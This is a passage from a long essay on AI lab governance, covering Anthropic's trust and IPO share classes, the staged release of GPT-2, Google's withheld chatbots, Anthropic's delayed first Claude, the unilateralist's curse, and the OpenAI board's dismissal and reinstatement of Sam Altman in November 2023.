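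The trustees have also changed. In October 2026 they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Christiano, the best-known alignment researcher among the original five, had left, and that September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That description seems right, but whether it is a fault depends on the trustees' job. They might need a machine learning researcher to judge a claim that a model is safe, though not to judge whether executives are being honest with their board.

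### What the stock-market filing gave the founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, added the founders' special share. Together with Lichtenberg's account of the filing, it gives this division of votes and money:

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
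| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The seven hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, roughly 10% of the company in total, so they control the general vote with a fairly small stake. They must use the special share together. If a majority can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

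Popular AI lists the members as the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, but Anthropic told The Next Web that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk a path to sole control of AGI. Anthropic's structure avoids that danger because no founder can act alone. It also protects the founders from investors who want faster returns. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. They may be, but if they make a serious mistake, the trust is the main body that could correct them.

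It is uncertain how well the trust could do that. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the power to override the trust now lies largely with the executives its directors supervise and those executives' staff. The founders might fail to win over the staff, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) emphasizes that changing the structure takes broad agreement among several parties. Still, trustees in a dispute with the founders would need a good part of the workforce on their side.

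Kevin Frazier, head of the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He also found no explicit rule that executives must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

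The board's safety and risk committee is made up of two directors in seats that the trust fills, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But Anthropic used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee. It declined to comment to Reuters, though it wrote in the filing that some of its provisions are there to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change."

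Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The trust has not yet publicly used its votes against the founders' wishes.

### From a dozen people to the stock market

By September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from companies including Google, Salesforce and Amazon. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz calculated from the filing that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

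Partners without votes can still press for growth. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the filing's exhibits show Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon has capped its own stake at 12%. A trust that elects directors can't do much about a condition like Google's. If Anthropic slowed down and missed its targets, it might lose money it had planned to spend on computing.

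Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share on November 18, with trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. By the time the sale closed, 1.127 billion shares were sold for about $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company rather than to existing stockholders (Anthropic, 2026).

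Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, and the seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together that would be about 13% of the company. This is a very large sum for charity, but giving away shares doesn't change what a company does, which is what Amodei's 75% was about. As for Anthropic's work, Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

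## Holding back a finished system: GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among the seven signers of the February 2019 post in which OpenAI refused to publish its full GPT-2 model. Three years later, at Anthropic, they held back a chatbot. Between those two decisions, Google kept two chatbots from the public, and the engineers who most wanted to release them left. All three labs had already trained their models, so the disputes were about who else should have access to them.

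### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 solely to predict the next word, using text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

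OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. By holding back the full GPT-2 model, it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." In May it formally adopted staged release, and by November it had published four sizes of the model.

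| 2019 | Parameters | The situation at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI withholds the three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI believes many groups can train a similar model, and shares the two larger ones with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI has spoken to more than five groups that have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers have released larger models |

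Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and asked outside researchers to test the models. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious.

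By November Cornell had credibility scores for three sizes of GPT-2: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. That was sensible once the 774-million-parameter model was public, but if a lab compares each model only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one.

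Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 extra training on extremist writing and got it to produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a working detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that also mislabeled 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written articles.

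After nine months of holding back the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it admitted it couldn't know of every threat. This doesn't settle whether the caution was necessary, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or nine months may have been too short to find out.

Staged release also works only while the lab keeps control of the withheld version. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and someone leaked the full model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

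### Publicity, or a rehearsal

Many researchers thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the theory that the company did so because journalists would write more about an AI that was too dangerous to release. The best evidence was that OpenAI had given reporters access to the model while refusing it to most researchers. OpenAI's February post also ended by inviting people to apply for jobs.

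A publicity stunt wouldn't have required nine months of testing, and OpenAI had warned in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published. Clark also told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI was setting an example, because people would need many examples of how to handle risky research if they ever built AGI, and AI had none. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own text generator, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." OpenAI may have wanted both publicity and a precedent, since a precedent is useful only if people hear about it.

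The stronger objection was that withholding the model blocked research. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, told VentureBeat that withholding it hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying it. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, so outsiders couldn't study those risks or look for remedies. OpenAI partly met this objection when it began sharing the larger models with partners it chose.

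Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued more broadly in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know about it, whereas restricting access may be the only defense against a destructive one, such as a nuclear weapon. He argued that Photoshop did little damage to society because everybody knows that people edit photographs. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people now relied on social media for the truth.

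Zhang's argument works better for news than for spam, where the sender needs to fool only a few people out of millions. But OpenAI couldn't show that GPT-2 would make either much worse. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told VentureBeat only that they weren't highly confident the good uses would outnumber the bad.

In 2025, OpenAI described its GPT-2 decision as excessive. Brundage, by then a former employee, objected both to this account of the history and to the burden of proof he saw OpenAI setting up. Under that rule, "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Concerns about GPT-2 could never have met that standard, and concerns about a more dangerous model might not meet it until the model had already done harm.

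### Google's chatbots and the people who left

OpenAI was deciding whether to publish GPT-2's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run the model on their own computer, and publishing them can't be undone. In 2020, OpenAI let customers use its next model, GPT-3, by sending requests to OpenAI's machines, and it could cut off anyone who misused the model. Google could have offered its chatbots the same way, so its reasons for refusing were different.

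In January 2020, Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that the engineer Daniel De Freitas had begun as a side project. Human raters judged whether replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79%, against 86% for humans and 56% for the best rival chatbots. Google said it would not offer a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias.

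De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind nearly all large language models, kept working on it. The result was LaMDA, whose largest version had 137 billion parameters. Google demonstrated it in May 2021 by having it talk as the planet Pluto and as a paper airplane.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that the two had asked to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to add it to Google Assistant and to show it to the public. Executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The Journal's sources were unnamed, but their account fits what Google had published about Meena. Google's researchers reported in their January 2022 paper on LaMDA that extra training had made its answers safer, though still less safe than people's.

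Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Search advertising brought in more than half of its parent company's revenue, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might reduce the number of ads people saw. Wrong answers would also embarrass Google more than they would a start-up. Shazeer later blamed the risk of embarrassment, saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun." By then he was running a competitor, and Google's caution about its brand would have looked much the same to him as its caution about safety.

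Chief executive Sundar Pichai asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay but wouldn't promise a release, according to the Journal. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and opened it to the public in September 2022. They left because Google was too slow, whereas in most splits at AI labs the people who leave say the lab is moving too fast. Google's managers therefore had reason to fear losing staff whether or not they released the system. In the same period, they were in a separate dispute with the company's ethics researchers.

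### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview running on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. The company was holding back GPT-4, a stronger model that it had finished training that August and was still testing. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days.

Google's leaders at first defended their caution. At a staff meeting that December, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red." In January, the Times described plans for more than 20 AI products, along with a faster approval process called the "green lane" and a decision to reconsider how much risk Google would accept.

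Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement showed it making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. The public got access on March 21. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready and might cause harm. Gennai said she had added to the list of risks and sent it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

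On either account, the people who assessed the risks could advise but no longer stop a release. Nothing suggests that LaMDA had become much safer in the months since Google last refused to release it, but waiting had become riskier for Google because customers could now go elsewhere.

In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and hire back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Google had avoided the risk of launching Shazeer's chatbot in 2021, but the deal cost far more than keeping him would have. He became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

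The reviewers' concerns seem more justified after what happened at Character.AI. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company and Google, saying that her son had killed himself after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle her case and several others. Because the cases were settled, no court ruled on who was responsible, and it isn't known whether Google's reviewers had this danger in mind.

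### What Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine. Amodei feared that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he decided to continue internal safety testing instead. Rajiv Singh reports in *Anthropic: The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First*, a 2026 retelling for Open Magazine, that some employees had argued for waiting for the same reason.

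There is less evidence from the time about the first Claude. In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a chat assistant with up to 52 billion parameters, so the company clearly had a working system, but they did not describe a decision to withhold it. The earliest explanation seems to be in Anthropic's March 2023 essay on its views about safety. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and put safety research ahead of public release, and that it generally tried not to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

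That explanation appeared more than three months after ChatGPT's release, when Anthropic already had a reason to present its late start as a choice. Still, it is consistent with what Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV: the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave it too little time to make its systems safe. Once someone else had started the race, Anthropic could release its own model. The accounts give the same reason for the delay, though their dates for the training differ slightly.

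Anthropic could also be patient because it didn't need sales right away. That April it had raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for months when Anthropic formally introduced it in March 2023, so the change was less sudden than the launch date suggests.

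Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that." Perrigo put the likely cost in the billions of dollars. Anthropic didn't know how much it would lose when it gave up a chance at fame in 2022, so the delay is weaker evidence of its commitment to safety than such a costly decision would usually be. Few people expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly, and OpenAI had presented its own as a research preview.

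In exchange, Amodei said, "probably the world gained a few months." That is about the most it could have gained, because only the delay before ChatGPT's release on November 30 counts. Claude had finished training about three months before then by Perrigo's account, or perhaps six by Anthropic's. OpenAI built ChatGPT's public version within weeks of Altman asking for it, so it could have responded quickly to an earlier Claude release.

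The gain may have been smaller still, because OpenAI hurried after hearing rumors of Anthropic's chatbot. Although Anthropic kept the model private, the rumors had some of the effect that Amodei had feared from a release. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut."

Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had since held back another model, Mythos, for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). Some lab employees would go further and never release the most capable models.

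### When any one group can release

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general problem with decisions like these in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several groups can each take some action alone, and once one of them takes it, the others can't undo it. If each group acts with probability p, independently of the rest, it holds back with probability 1 − p. All n groups hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is

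1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five groups and p = 20%, this comes to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the same five groups decided by majority vote, the chance would be about 6%.

A harmful release can happen even if no group is reckless. Suppose releasing a model would do slightly more harm than good, and each group estimates the effect honestly but with some error. The group that releases it will be the one whose error makes release look best, and that error is likely to be larger when there are more groups. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that groups share their evidence, take into account that others have considered the same choice and held back, or accept a joint decision even when they disagree with it.

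Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, spent about 200 hours training a copy of GPT-2 on free computing from Google and announced that he would release it on July 1, 2019. He published 11,000 words explaining why and asked people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post on the episode, recounts that an hour with Clark and two colleagues from OpenAI didn't persuade him not to release the model, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI did. Leahy still doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, but he decided that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns before a dangerous model arrived.

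A commenter pointed out that Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy, because it turned out weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy that August, within days of OpenAI's third release. Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, which published open models in the style of GPT-3, and then Conjecture, the company that argued against speeding up AI.

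The simple formula treats release as a single decision, but a group that holds back this month can change its mind next month. If five groups each have a 3% chance of releasing in any month, the chance that at least one releases within nine months is 1 − 0.97⁴⁵, or about 75%. OpenAI's example persuaded several groups to wait, which lowered their monthly chance of releasing for a while but couldn't keep it at zero.

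The formula fits the chatbots of 2022 less well. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had one, and Google and Anthropic waited while OpenAI released its chatbot. But their choices weren't independent, since OpenAI moved faster because of Anthropic, and Google moved faster because of OpenAI. They also didn't share a single goal, because a lab that releases first gets customers and investors even if its release does harm. Amodei compared his own decision to the prisoner's dilemma, which sharing evidence wouldn't solve.

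The curse also requires that the release was a mistake, which is disputed. ChatGPT set off a race, but it also alerted governments to the dangers of AI, as Perrigo notes. Meta had put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on the web in August 2022, and Character.AI opened a month later, but neither started anything comparable. Amodei may have been right that Claude was good enough to start a race, but those two launches suggest that this wasn't certain.

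Inside a company, the opposite problem can occur. If five reviewers must all approve a release, and each independently has an 80% chance of approving it, the chance of approval is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One reviewer's mistake may then block a good product. These numbers are invented, but Shazeer and De Freitas faced a similar problem at Google, where several levels of management could refuse them. Leaving freed them from Google's veto and made them one more group that could release a chatbot on its own.

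## Using the board: OpenAI in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, a larger power than that of Google's managers, who could refuse to release a chatbot. They dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and by the next Tuesday they had agreed to take him back. The testimony that has come out since, most of it through Elon Musk's lawsuit, gives little support to many people's assumption that the directors had been trying to slow AI down.

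### Four votes out of six

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo headed the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology. OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal that none of these outsiders held equity in OpenAI. The board controlled the capped-profit company through the nonprofit.

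The directors' legal authority was fairly clear. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and judging the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job, and that a board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but a law firm OpenAI hired also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

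Removing Altman also depended on who was on the board. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn questioning in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it hadn't seemed feasible to him until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam." With six directors, a majority required all four who weren't Altman or Brockman.

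### From Friday to Tuesday

The board's only stated reason for removing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. They gave no example in the announcement. They also described a "deliberative review process," which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's later testimony that they had rushed.

| Date | The directors | Everyone else |
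|---|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16 | Four directors sign a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief | |
| Friday, November 17 | They tell Altman on a video call, then announce it | Brockman and three senior colleagues resign |
| Saturday, November 18 | They discuss a merger with Anthropic, that day or the next | |
| Sunday, November 19 | They replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch | Murati moves to rehire Altman |
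| Monday, November 20 | Sutskever turns against the dismissal | Staff threaten to leave for Microsoft |
| Tuesday, November 21 | They agree to take Altman back | |

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). Around 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," Murati answered. "Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors had explained to her why he couldn't be chief executive. He asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. He also offered to walk away if that would help.

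That Sunday the directors issued a second statement, calling the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." They added that Altman's lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company. This explained why candor mattered to them, but they still gave the staff no specific incident to judge for themselves.

### Sutskever's evidence

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, as Robertson and Lopatto reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). After further talks, one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo and sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear."

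On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In one example, Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run, so Sutskever was a party to some of the disputes he was reporting. He thought Altman should be dismissed, and he wrote a second memo criticizing Brockman.

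Another example came from the quarrel that preceded Anthropic's founding. According to the memo, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these terms were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Amodei had complained in those years that Altman made conflicting promises, so people on both sides of the quarrel had come to distrust Altman for much the same reason.

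The memo had a serious weakness in its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. He also repeated a claim that Y Combinator, Altman's former employer, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had heard this from another executive and told Sutskever, who didn't check it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't interviewed the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

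Sutskever had reasons to protect OpenAI when he testified. He still owned a stake in it, worth about $7 billion by the trial, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests make his criticism of Altman more credible, but they are also a reason to treat his criticism of the other directors with some care.

### What Murati, Toner and McCauley added

Murati had put her complaints in writing more than a year earlier. In a document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she described "constant panic" and a company trying to do everything, and do it fast, under pressure to change priorities. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how the company reached it. At the trial she stood by the criticisms but called them "completely management related."

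One of Murati's complaints did involve safety. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She said this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever had included the episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, in his memo. In his deposition, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

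Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without the review. Asked to assume this was true, Schizer said no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning is sound, since a chief executive who misreports a harmless case could misreport a dangerous one. But he was answering a hypothetical question, and the testimony doesn't establish what happened to the model.

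Toner's reasons for removing Altman concerned his honesty, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two senior managers, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. No single act led to the decision. According to one report of her testimony, she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to another, she learned about it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts could be true. She was one of the six people in charge of OpenAI, and ChatGPT was its most important product, but she wasn't surprised to learn about it this way because she was used to the board knowing little.

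Toner had a dispute of her own with Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Her seat was in some doubt weeks before she voted to dismiss Altman, so his defenders can say that she acted before he could remove her. This can't explain the other three votes, one of which was Sutskever's.

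In a video deposition shown to the jury, McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behavior and of a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had joined the board in 2018, cautiously hopeful about a structure that was meant to resist pressure from investors but worked only if the executives kept the board informed.

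Altman rejected all of this. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust when he spoke to the jury, and wouldn't concede that the board had dismissed him for lying. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Quartz (2026) reported that he described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had barely justified it. Several people who disliked the decision for other reasons agreed with him on that last point.

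### Was it about the pace of development?

The explanation that the board fired Altman over safety appeared almost at once. On November 18, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reported that Altman had been pushing OpenAI to become the leading AI business and that some employees saw this as a betrayal of its mission. The safety explanation was a reasonable guess on the second day, because Sutskever and Toner were both known for taking AI's dangers seriously and the board had explained almost nothing.

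No director has testified to asking Altman to delay or cancel a model, or to dismissing him for refusing. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or "the pace of development." On its own, that finding would deserve some suspicion, because OpenAI published only a summary and a new board whose selection Altman had influenced commissioned the review. But Toner and McCauley too talked mainly about honesty and oversight, although they were testifying in a case where evidence of a revolt over safety would have greatly helped Musk's lawyers.

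Sutskever's memo contains the best evidence for the other view. He wrote that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). But when he explained this at the trial, he said that executives who lack correct information can't reach "any grand goal." That objection would apparently apply even at a company whose product posed no danger.

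The directors probably found dishonesty intolerable because of their concern for safety. McCauley worried about weak oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher," and Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi." The directors were deciding who should be in charge when OpenAI had to choose between building and waiting, a choice they hadn't yet reached themselves. If they had won, OpenAI might have become more cautious, but Murati, their first pick to run it, had led the development of ChatGPT.

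### Why the directors lost

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Press reports at the time put OpenAI's total staff at about 770.

Sutskever and Brockman had warned Musk in 2017 that one person's resignation is a weak threat. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, which proved stronger than the board's legal authority and protected Altman instead of restraining him.

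The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of them. People who leave a lab usually have to find money and computers and then rebuild what they had, as Anthropic's founders did. Microsoft already owned the supercomputers OpenAI depended on and had a license to OpenAI's technology. It had committed $13 billion without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella complained in a 2022 email about spending so much without "control of destiny." His offer to hire the staff gave him a good deal of control for a few days in November 2023.

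Employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, they had been waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. This very likely influenced many of the employees who signed, though nobody can say how many. Sutskever testified that he hadn't been worried about his own equity that weekend.

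Some people signed for reasons closer to the directors' own. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a report in Sarkari Forms. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many employees trusted Altman. By Monday they were choosing between his return and the end of the organization, and someone who thought poorly of him could still prefer his return.

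The directors had also prepared badly. They named Murati as interim chief without securing her support. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve only if they could "legitimize" the decision, but wouldn't tell her team that her complaints had helped cause it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." By the end of the weekend, Murati's name was first on the letter demanding Altman's return.

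The board's silence made this worse. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, so the directors could hardly publish it without exposing her, and they had nothing else to show. Shear, their second interim chief, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor and called the whole episode "amateur city." McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." The board had given the staff no detailed explanation of its own.

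Sutskever blamed haste, the board's inexperience and "legal advice that wasn't very good." He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He signed their letter on Monday and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). At the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" to save the company. The three outside directors could still have outvoted him on the remaining four-person board. But they had lost the only member who worked at OpenAI, and he had also written their case.

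### Anthropic, and the option of letting OpenAI fail

The merger talks took place the same weekend. By Sutskever's account, Toner told the board about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic and for Anthropic's leaders to take over OpenAI. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei were on a call that followed, in which Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly. Sutskever recalled that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all.

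OpenAI's lawyer drew out this testimony while also asking about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic, no doubt to suggest divided loyalties. A more ordinary explanation for the plan is that the directors had just lost their president and several senior researchers, so they needed one of the very few people who could run a frontier lab. Still, the plan would have put OpenAI's staff under people who had left after bitter quarrels with its leaders, and it's hard to see how that could have calmed anyone.

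At one meeting that week, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI was a charity whose purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, so its directors had no duty to keep it going if it was doing more harm than good, though her reply sounds outrageous as a remark about a business. A board that can never accept closure will also have to give in to anyone who credibly threatens to bring it about.

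Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she'd be right, but said that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No' for me." Microsoft's offer supports him. Closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work that worried the directors, because most of the same people would have continued it a few weeks later at Microsoft, which had no charitable mission.

### The new board and the unpublished report

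Altman testified that he would return only if the old directors left, and that he wanted a "stable" board that "would work with me." Investors had no right to choose the nonprofit's directors, but Microsoft, the largest investor, helped to choose them. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

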